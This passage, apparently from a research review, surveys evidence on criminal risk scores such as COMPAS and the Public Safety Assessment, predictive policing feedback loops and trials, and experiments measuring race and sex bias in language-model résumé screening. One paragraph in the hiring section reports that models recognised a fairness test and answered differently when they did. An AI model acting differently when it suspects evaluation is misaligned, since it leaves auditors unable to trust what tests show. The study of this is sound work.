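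equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, named after the journal that published their article, objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample on which to validate their results. It also called the figure of 137 inputs false, because most of the questions concern a defendant's needs and do not feed into the risk score. That correction does the company little good. If COMPAS uses only a few of the answers, it is less surprising that two facts can match it, and critics got the number wrong because the company had not published the right one.

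Secrecy also left open the more important question of how much of the racial gap in scores was due to age. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the current charge and later arrests. But its model sorted people into three age bands, and age was the strongest predictor. If the real formula treats age more finely, and Black defendants were younger within each band, the model would wrongly attribute some of the effect of age to race. Chouldechova used exact ages and looked only at people with no new arrest. The odds of a higher-risk label for Black defendants were 2.6 times those for white defendants before adjustment and 1.72 times after. Her model assumed that age has a linear effect, which may also be wrong.

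If the COMPAS formula were public, anyone could check the scores by recalculating them. Because it is not, Rudin and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer COMPAS from the Florida records, as Barenstein recounts. The secrecy creates a more immediate problem for defendants, who cannot tell whether a clerk's typing error raised their scores. Eric Loomis raised a related complaint about COMPAS in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*.

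### The case for using scores anyway

None of these faults shows that judges do better on their own. Chouldechova, whose formula critics of COMPAS often cite, ended her paper by warning against abandoning data-driven tools because of bad headlines. She pointed to many studies in which statistical formulas predicted more accurately than professionals, and to studies of racial bias in human decisions.

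*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used bail cases from New York City to estimate how much an algorithm's predictions could improve on judges' decisions. Nobody can see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the study relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others, although they see similar cases. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until as many people were jailed as under a strict judge, and compared the results with those of the strict judges.

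Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut pretrial failures, which in New York were chiefly missed court dates, by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 40% with no rise in failures. These are large gains for many defendants and the public, but the simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm's ranking. In real courtrooms, judges see the score and then decide for themselves.

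### What judges did with the scores

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which had made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that young people get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges tend to treat youth as grounds for mercy. A judge who departs from the score for that reason has not necessarily made a mistake, because he or she may care about something besides prediction.

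Both studies compared courts and cases after the fact. A randomised trial gives firmer evidence, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported early results from what they believed was the first such trial of risk scores in real courts. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the score with nine inputs and published weights, not COMPAS. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judicial officer deciding on release got a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the number was even. With or without the printout, officers had the police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

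In the first 1,891 cases, 74.8% of people were released on a signature, with no payment, when the officers had no score, and 74.4% when they had one. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the score made the officers more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to test whether officers made more accurate decisions with the score. A correct decision meant cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or reoffended, and release without payment for someone who would not. Randomisation helps with unseen outcomes because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released. If officers with the score release fewer of those people, they must be wrongly demanding bail from more of them.

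Officers disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. Seeing it did not detectably change their rate of wrong decisions. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% when officers decided on their own. Many of the extra bail demands would have been unnecessary, especially for non-white defendants.

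Whether the officers made better decisions than the score depends on how bad one thinks an unnecessary bail demand is compared with a mistaken release. On missed court dates, the officers did clearly better if the unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. On violent crime, they did better even if it is only about a third as bad. The researchers also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it made worse decisions. That result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

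*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the final report and covers all 30 months of the trial. The score affected some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, officers released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of the group with scores had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% of the group without. The groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

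Griffin and colleagues offered two explanations, which they described as best guesses. The score may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect, since the researchers estimated that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score used to set bail could not have done much.

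A trial also measures the combined effect of a score and the judges who read it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges who respond to scores with different biases, and tracked how far the estimated effect moved from the original. A trial in a county with different judges could therefore find a different effect.

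In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The assessment's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions, whereas in Wisconsin they had been harsher. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not have the score and 23.6% when they did. When the assessment recommended release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation still followed it only 28% of the time, while judges who had not seen it made the same decision 20% of the time. Combining the published figures gives new-crime rates over two years of about 16.3% without the score and 17.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

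The Utah researchers think risk scores predict the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, and a court treats a high score as a reason to demand bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of a new arrest, and cash bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. They get the same score, although bail would reduce the risk only for the first. For some people, bail might even raise the risk. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would compare the likely outcomes of each possible decision and include the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well.

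The researchers used the framework to judge the existing assessment and have not built one of their own. They assumed that they had seen everything the judges saw, which is more plausible than usual because the judges decided entirely on paper. Whether judges did better with the assessment than without it depended on the values the researchers put in. The assessment made Utah judges more lenient, so decisions made with it came out ahead more often when the researchers attributed more harm to cash bail itself.

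## Simulations and field trials of predictive policing

Unlike a court's risk score, which rates people the police have already arrested, predictive policing affects whom they arrest, because it tells officers where to patrol or whom to watch. It is hard to test because officers who follow a forecast may prevent the crime it predicted, or find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and either outcome changes the figures that researchers would use to check the forecast. Simulations suggest that the software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true level of crime there, while the best-known trial with real patrols reported a fall in crime.

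### From crime reports to a map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the method behind PredPol, for years the best-known place-based program in the United States. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in each box *n* at time *t*:

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

The background rate μₙ comes from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, which happened at times *t*ᵢ. Each new crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The number θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off. As an invented example, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the expected rate triples to 0.03. A week later it is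 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to the background rate.

Nobody knows which burglaries set off which others, so the program estimates the probability that each crime was set off by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to recalculate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the Los Angeles trial it did this at 4 a.m. every day and put the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map for each shift.

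PredPol said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems (The Markup, 2021). But crime records, like the arrest records used in court risk scores, depend partly on where the police look, and the formula cannot correct for that.

### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the algorithm that PredPol's founders had published on 2010 drug crime records from Oakland, California. Lum worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights abuses. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime really happened by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's make-up.

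The survey implied that drug use was spread across Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in a few places. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* puts recorded drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard at about 200 times the level elsewhere. Based on the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey estimates of their drug use were similar. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it recommended those places more and more strongly.

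Critics objected that a survey shows where drug users live, which may not be where they commit drug crimes. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the feedback loop does not depend on the survey, because even records that start out representative become unrepresentative once officers follow the program.

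A better objection is that police forces mostly did not use the software this way. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler point out in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based programs use crimes the public reports, such as burglary, rather than drug arrests. Two of the three co-founded PredPol, but the objection is sound, and the choice of data greatly affects how the feedback loop behaves.

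### The feedback loop, step by step

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled predictive policing with one officer and two districts. Each day the program sends the officer to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes into the records. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

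Suppose two districts have equal crime, and an officer visiting either one finds a crime with probability λ. District A has 60 recorded crimes and district B has 40, perhaps because police patrolled A more in the past. If the officer is sent to each district with probability equal to its share of recorded crimes, the chance of a new record the next day is 0.6λ in A and 0.4λ in B, so on average 60% of new records come from A. After another 1,000 recorded crimes, the expected totals are 660 and 440. A's expected share stays at 60% however long the patrols continue, even though the districts have equal crime.

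Any single run of this process will differ a little from the average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution with the starting counts as its two parameters. With counts of 60 and 40, about two-thirds of runs end between 55% and 65%, and only about 2% end at or below 50%. With counts of 6 and 4, the average is the same but the results vary much more. A long history of skewed patrols therefore makes the skew more likely to persist than a short one does.

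The result is worse if the officer always goes to the district with more recorded crimes. The officer goes to A first, every crime found there widens A's lead, and the officer never visits B. After 900 more recorded crimes, A has 960 and B still has 40, so A's share is 96% and rising. PredPol's daily map is closer to this rule than to a weighted coin toss, because only the 20 highest-ranked boxes get directed patrols.

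A small real difference in crime can also grow into a large difference in patrols. Suppose the officer again chooses by weighted coin toss, but finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With patrols split equally, A produces 47.6% of new records, so the officer goes there slightly less often, and A's share then shrinks further. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols. In a simulation with Oakland's records, they compared the district with the most drug incidents on file (609) with a randomly chosen one that had only 7. By the survey estimates, the first had only about 1.6 times as much daily drug crime as the second, but it ended up with all the patrols.

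Reports from the public weaken the loop, because victims call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If the two districts have equal crime and victims in both report it equally, the 60–40 record gradually returns to 50–50. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, and the program gives reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46.4% of patrols, slightly below its fair share of 47.6%. But in their simulations of the PredPol algorithm itself, the forecasts still strayed from the true rates when they included reported crimes.

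They also found a simple correction, which is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. In the 60–40 example, the program would keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. Since 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, the two equal districts then add records at the same rate, and the old skew fades. In simulations with this correction, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the true rates. To use it, a police force must record whether a patrol or a caller reported each crime. The correction also relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate, which may not hold if officers search people more readily in one district than in another.

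### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran their field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose the same number of boxes on a map for officers to patrol, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. A random draw decided whose map the officers received. The maps had the same format, and officers did not know that they came from two sources. Commanders asked officers to spend spare time in the boxes and let them choose their tactics. The trial produced 510 days of data across the three divisions.

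To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers checked each map on days when officers were using the other one. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1%. The algorithm also did better than an analyst in two districts of Kent, in England, with 9.8% against 6.8% in one and 6.8% against 4.0% in the other.

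The evidence on crime reduction is weaker. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week per division. They estimated this by modeling how crime varied with patrol minutes and comparing average patrol time in the boxes with none. The trial randomized which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. Officers have less spare time on days with more crime, so crime could be lower when patrol time was higher even if the patrols deterred nobody.

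The analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5% fall, which was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between that and the algorithm's 7.4%. Brantingham and colleagues later conceded that the trial was not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it did.

The paper discloses that two of its seven authors co-founded PredPol, and that they and three others held stock in the company. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. These ties do not make the accuracy results wrong, and the study's design protected them well, but an independent repeat would have been more useful than the paper's projected saving of $17 million a year. That projection compares the software with no patrols in the boxes, when the city's real alternative was to have an analyst choose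 the boxes using a map.

### Who was arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to ask whether the algorithm changed the ethnic mix of arrests. They compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. The mix did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly on the algorithm's days.

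Inside the boxes, though, officers made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose the locations as on days when the analyst did. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were similar or lower with the algorithm, at 10.7% versus 10.3% with the analyst in Southwest and 8.5% versus 14.9% in Foothill. The explanation is reasonable, but residents of those boxes still saw more arrests.

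Because the comparison used the analysts' maps as its baseline, it would show no difference if officers treated minorities equally unfairly on both sets of days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

### Shreveport and Plainfield

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial without a software company, building their own model from past property crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year. The US Justice Department's research arm funded the experiment, and RAND, an American research institute with no product to sell, evaluated it. In 2012 three districts sent overtime patrols to blocks that the model rated as likely to have a property crime in the next month. Three similar districts sent overtime patrols to places where property crimes had recently clustered, so the trial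 tested whether forecasts improve on an ordinary crime map.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts, though with only six districts, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The police never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and monthly patrol hours fell by more than 60% over the trial. Two of the forecast districts, under one commander, had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, when effort was high. The third, which used different tactics and fewer hours, had no significant change. Officers' time and tactics may therefore have mattered more than the forecasts, but two districts under one commander are too little evidence to be sure.

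The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's forecasts but hardly used them. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the non-profit newsroom The Markup, compared 23,631 of the forecasts, from February to December 2018, with crime reports. Each forecast was for one type of crime in one box on the map during a shift of a little over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults together and 0.1% for burglaries. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not reply to requests for comment.

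The reporters excluded the 129 forecast boxes that police cars had visited, because an officer's presence might have deterred the predicted crime. Including those boxes gave much the same result. Plainfield's police said that even those visits were coincidences. The department had paid $20,500 for the first year.

The figure from Plainfield looks far worse than the one from Los Angeles partly because they measure different things. The Markup measured the share of forecast boxes that had a crime (the positive predictive value), while Mohler and colleagues measured the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. On The Markup's measure, the algorithm in Southwest Los Angeles scored about 1%, with 46 crimes in roughly 4,680 boxes. Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so even perfect software could not have scored above 28%. A fairer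 test would compare the forecasts with boxes chosen at random or by an experienced officer. Still, visiting 200 boxes to find one crime may not be a good use of patrol time.

### Why the simulations and the trial disagree

Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, which police mostly discover themselves, while the Los Angeles trial used burglary and vehicle crime, which victims mostly report. In Ensign and colleagues' model, that difference is enough to reduce a runaway feedback loop to a small error. The simulations compared patrols with estimates of true crime, whereas the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts.

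The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because no division took part for more than eight months. The algorithm also relearned each morning from the division's crime reports, including those from days when officers followed the analyst's map. In the Southwest division, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still on its map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. A feedback loop could produce this persistence, but so could stable hotspots.

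PredPol's founders accept part of the critics' case. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if a program used data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

But reported crime is also biased. The Markup cites US government surveys in which victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and in which Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. If two districts have the same number of burglaries but one accounts for 55% of the reports, the program will send it about 55% of the patrols. This error persists but does not grow. An earlier investigation by The Markup found that forecasts in 38 American cities fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The Markup could not establish how much of the disparity came from real differences in crime and how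 much from differences in reporting.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a list of 426 residents thought to be at high risk of gun violence, forecasting risk for people instead of places. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND. The Justice Department's research arm funded both the evaluation and the programme. The model, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, counted how many homicide victims had been arrested with each person, and how many had been arrested with that person's fellow arrestees. Police staff then adjusted the list by hand.

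District commanders received names but almost no guidance on how to use them. Most told their officers to contact the people on the list, by visiting their homes or stopping them if they saw them. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned he was on the list when an officer came to his door, according to Oakland North.

Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the following year, three were on the list. That is 0.7% of the people listed, while 0.4% of the 17,754 other people with similar links to homicide victims were killed. Since the police had not chosen the names at random, Saunders and colleagues weighted this second group to resemble the people on the list in age, sex, arrest history and risk score. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. It made an arrest for a shooting 2.88 times as likely, but this estimate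 is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the weighted comparison group.

Chicago's police offered the explanation that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, a list meant to protect possible victims had become a source of suspects. This practice also creates a feedback loop for individuals, because each arrest seems to confirm the forecast. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If arrests count towards that figure, some of the apparent accuracy may come from officers using the list.

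### What police forces use now

Chicago's police retired the risk scores in late 2019. The city's inspector general reported soon afterwards that the scores had been unreliable, that officers had not been properly trained to use them, and that arrests could count against people even if they never led to a conviction. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020. Its police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, but campaigners had opposed the program for years, and the department's inspector general could not determine in 2019 whether it reduced crime.

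Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to SoundThinking, a larger company that sells software for managing patrols. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had acquired another forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018. Forecasting is now one feature of a wider patrol system, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify and test.

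In Britain, Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, saying that the software forecast crime well but that it was harder to show it had reduced crime. Other forces kept using their own systems. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used some form of prediction, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. It argued that the systems repeat the racial bias in stop-and-search and other police records, and called for a ban. This would go further than the EU's ban, which covers only some person-based prediction. That August, the government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

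The National Police Chiefs' Council replied to Amnesty that forces use many kinds of data to make the most of limited resources, and that targeted patrols in high-crime areas deter serious violence. Mohler and colleagues cite good evidence for such patrols, including a Philadelphia experiment in which areas with foot patrols had 23% less crime than comparison areas. But Philadelphia chose those areas from a ranking of past crime, not a forecast that changed each day, so the experiment is better evidence for the patrols than for the software. The council also did not specify which records each British system uses, and Ensign and colleagues' model suggests that the choice of records largely determines whether a feedback loop develops.

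## Experiments on software that screens job applicants

In 2014 engineers at Amazon began building programs that read job applicants' résumés and gave each person one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). They said it also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but the programs could still have found other ways of sorting people that disadvantaged women. The company eventually gave up on the project.

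Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at them but had not relied on the rankings alone. The case is good evidence that software can learn a preference for men from hiring records. Amazon never released the software or its scores, so the case doesn't show how many women lost a job because of the tool.

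### Changing only the name

Researchers measure bias in screening software by running experiments on programs they can get access to, using a method that economists developed to test employers. The method is to send out pairs of applications that match except for one detail, usually a name that most readers associate with a particular race or sex, and count the replies. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black-sounding names and about 9.7% of those with white-sounding names. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and still found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

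Because the two applications differ only in the name, the name must cause any systematic difference in the answers. With software, a researcher can easily repeat the comparison thousands of times. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each applicant. In most pairs both applicants got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the white-named applicant got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If the name made no difference, each group would have been favoured in about half of the 1,396 pairs with different answers.

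Details other than names can also affect how a model ranks a résumé. An earlier experiment found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned awards related to disability. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had models choose between two résumés for the same candidate, one written by the model itself and the other by a human or another model.

These experiments can show that an applicant's name affected the result, but not that race alone did, because a name also hints at class, education and nationality. They cannot show whether the software picks good workers, because the two applicants in each pair are equally qualified by design. Most commercial screening products are closed to outsiders, including those of Workday, which faces a class action over its software. So nearly all the published experiments test general-purpose models that an employer might use, not the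 products that employers buy.

### A preference that reversed

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, which a program can use to measure how close a résumé is to a job description. The study put 120 names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked which groups' résumés were closest. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and female names in 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, scoring below those of other groups in up to 100% of comparisons.

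Those percentages show how often a group won, but not by how much. They also depended on details unrelated to hiring. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, raised the number of biased results by up to 22.2%. Changing how the researchers matched names by how common they were could change whether white or Black names won most of the tests. All three models were derived from the base model Mistral-7B, so the study is closer to a test of one model family than of three independent products.

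Other studies from the same period found instead that models favoured women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed the paired experiment as a standard method for auditors and tried it on applications for teaching jobs. They found moderate gaps by race and sex, and the models modestly favoured women. The gaps changed little when they varied the application material or the framing of the task. A 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés found that a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

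Gao and colleagues offer the clearest account of how such results can both be right. They ran the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using real job postings. These are five of the models:

| Model | Callback gap by race | Callback gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
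| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | 0.18 points for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points for Black names | none detectable |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | none detectable | none detectable |

Among the other models, the largest gap by race was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and the largest by sex was 5.80 points in favour of women. No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white names or men. The researchers think the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their 14 models dates from 2023.

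Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models scored each application from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Applications with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than those with white names, which is either a small real advantage or noise. The study had only 12 base applications for each field and could have missed a modest ranking penalty in lending or triage.

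### Prompt, context and task

The direction and size of a gap also depend on what the researchers ask. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instruction in place, the gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's company description. Asking the models to reason step by step removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers added a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

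Every gap that appeared favoured Black or female candidates. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description, the most obvious possible cause, made little difference. A reviewer could not have spotted the problem by reading the models' explanations. In 63 cases, changing only the signal of race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

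Karvonen and Marks (Marks works for Anthropic, Claude's developer) also tried to reduce the gaps by changing the model's internal activity. They averaged that activity on texts signalling each group and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or sex. While the model read an application, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, but the change lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model from its developer cannot use it.

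Results depend on the task as well as the context. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to suggest a salary, list suitable jobs and write a short recommendation. Every model suggested a higher average salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists differed much less, though those for men leaned slightly towards management. A model could therefore invite women to interview more often and still suggest paying them less.

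The salary gap reflects more than the name, because the researchers also described women with words such as "understanding" and men with words such as "technical". With identical wording for both on 300 résumés, three of four models still estimated a higher salary for the male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and their choice of adjectives explained the rest.

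Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what the request had been for, the models described a fairness test in 89% of cases. The researchers then disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, so that each race appeared equally often at each level. The models then described a fairness test in only 2% of cases, and the researchers still detected no racial gap.

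Being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest racial effect on the same ranking, though the study was too small to be sure that the effect of position was larger. Employers can easily deal with this by shuffling the applications and running the ranking several times.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to whether a difference in selection rates deserves attention. A group's impact ratio should be at least 0.8. If an employer selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67, which suggests disparate impact. If it selects 90% of men and 80% of women, the gap is still ten points, but the ratio is 0.89 and the employer passes.

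The callbacks in the 2004 experiment also give a ratio of 0.67 (6.5% divided by 9.7%), so the human recruiters in Boston and Chicago would have failed under the rule. A 2-point gap such as GPT-3.5-turbo's would pass comfortably if the callback rates were 48% and 50%, but fail if they were 4% and 6%. Employers therefore can't apply the rule to experiments that report only the gap in points, because they also need the callback rates.

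The ratio is also unreliable for small numbers. An employer that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women also gets 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. A tool that passes can still do a lot of damage at scale, because a 2-percentage-point gap in callback rates means 20,000 fewer callbacks for every million applicants in the disfavoured group. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, add that the threshold comes from American practice and may not suit other countries. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios, so those audits have the same weaknesses.

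### Whether recruiters correct the software

Employers usually answer concerns about biased rankings by pointing to the person who reads them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested that safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates for quality, then showed participants recommendations that they had deliberately skewed. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

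| What the software recommended | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that the participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 49% |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 49% |
| White candidates more often | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Other candidates more often | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only a little. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand moved choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

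The experiment may exaggerate how readily recruiters follow the software. When four candidates are equally good and time is short, following a recommendation is a sensible way to break the tie, and participants had no reason to think the recommendations were racially skewed. They were also not choosing people they would work with. Real recruiters sometimes have strong evidence that one candidate is better, and the study cannot show whether they would overrule the software in those cases. Aylin Caliskan, its senior researcher, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

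Kaya, who works for the Danish job portal Jobindex, did have such data. The portal's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs, with names, photos and sex hidden, and contact about 20 people for each vacancy. Since 2023 the software has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can ignore. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's chances of being on the final list to men's in 58,765 vacancies. If the recruiters had contacted the software's top picks, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they ignored the software's list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 when they checked that list and then searched.

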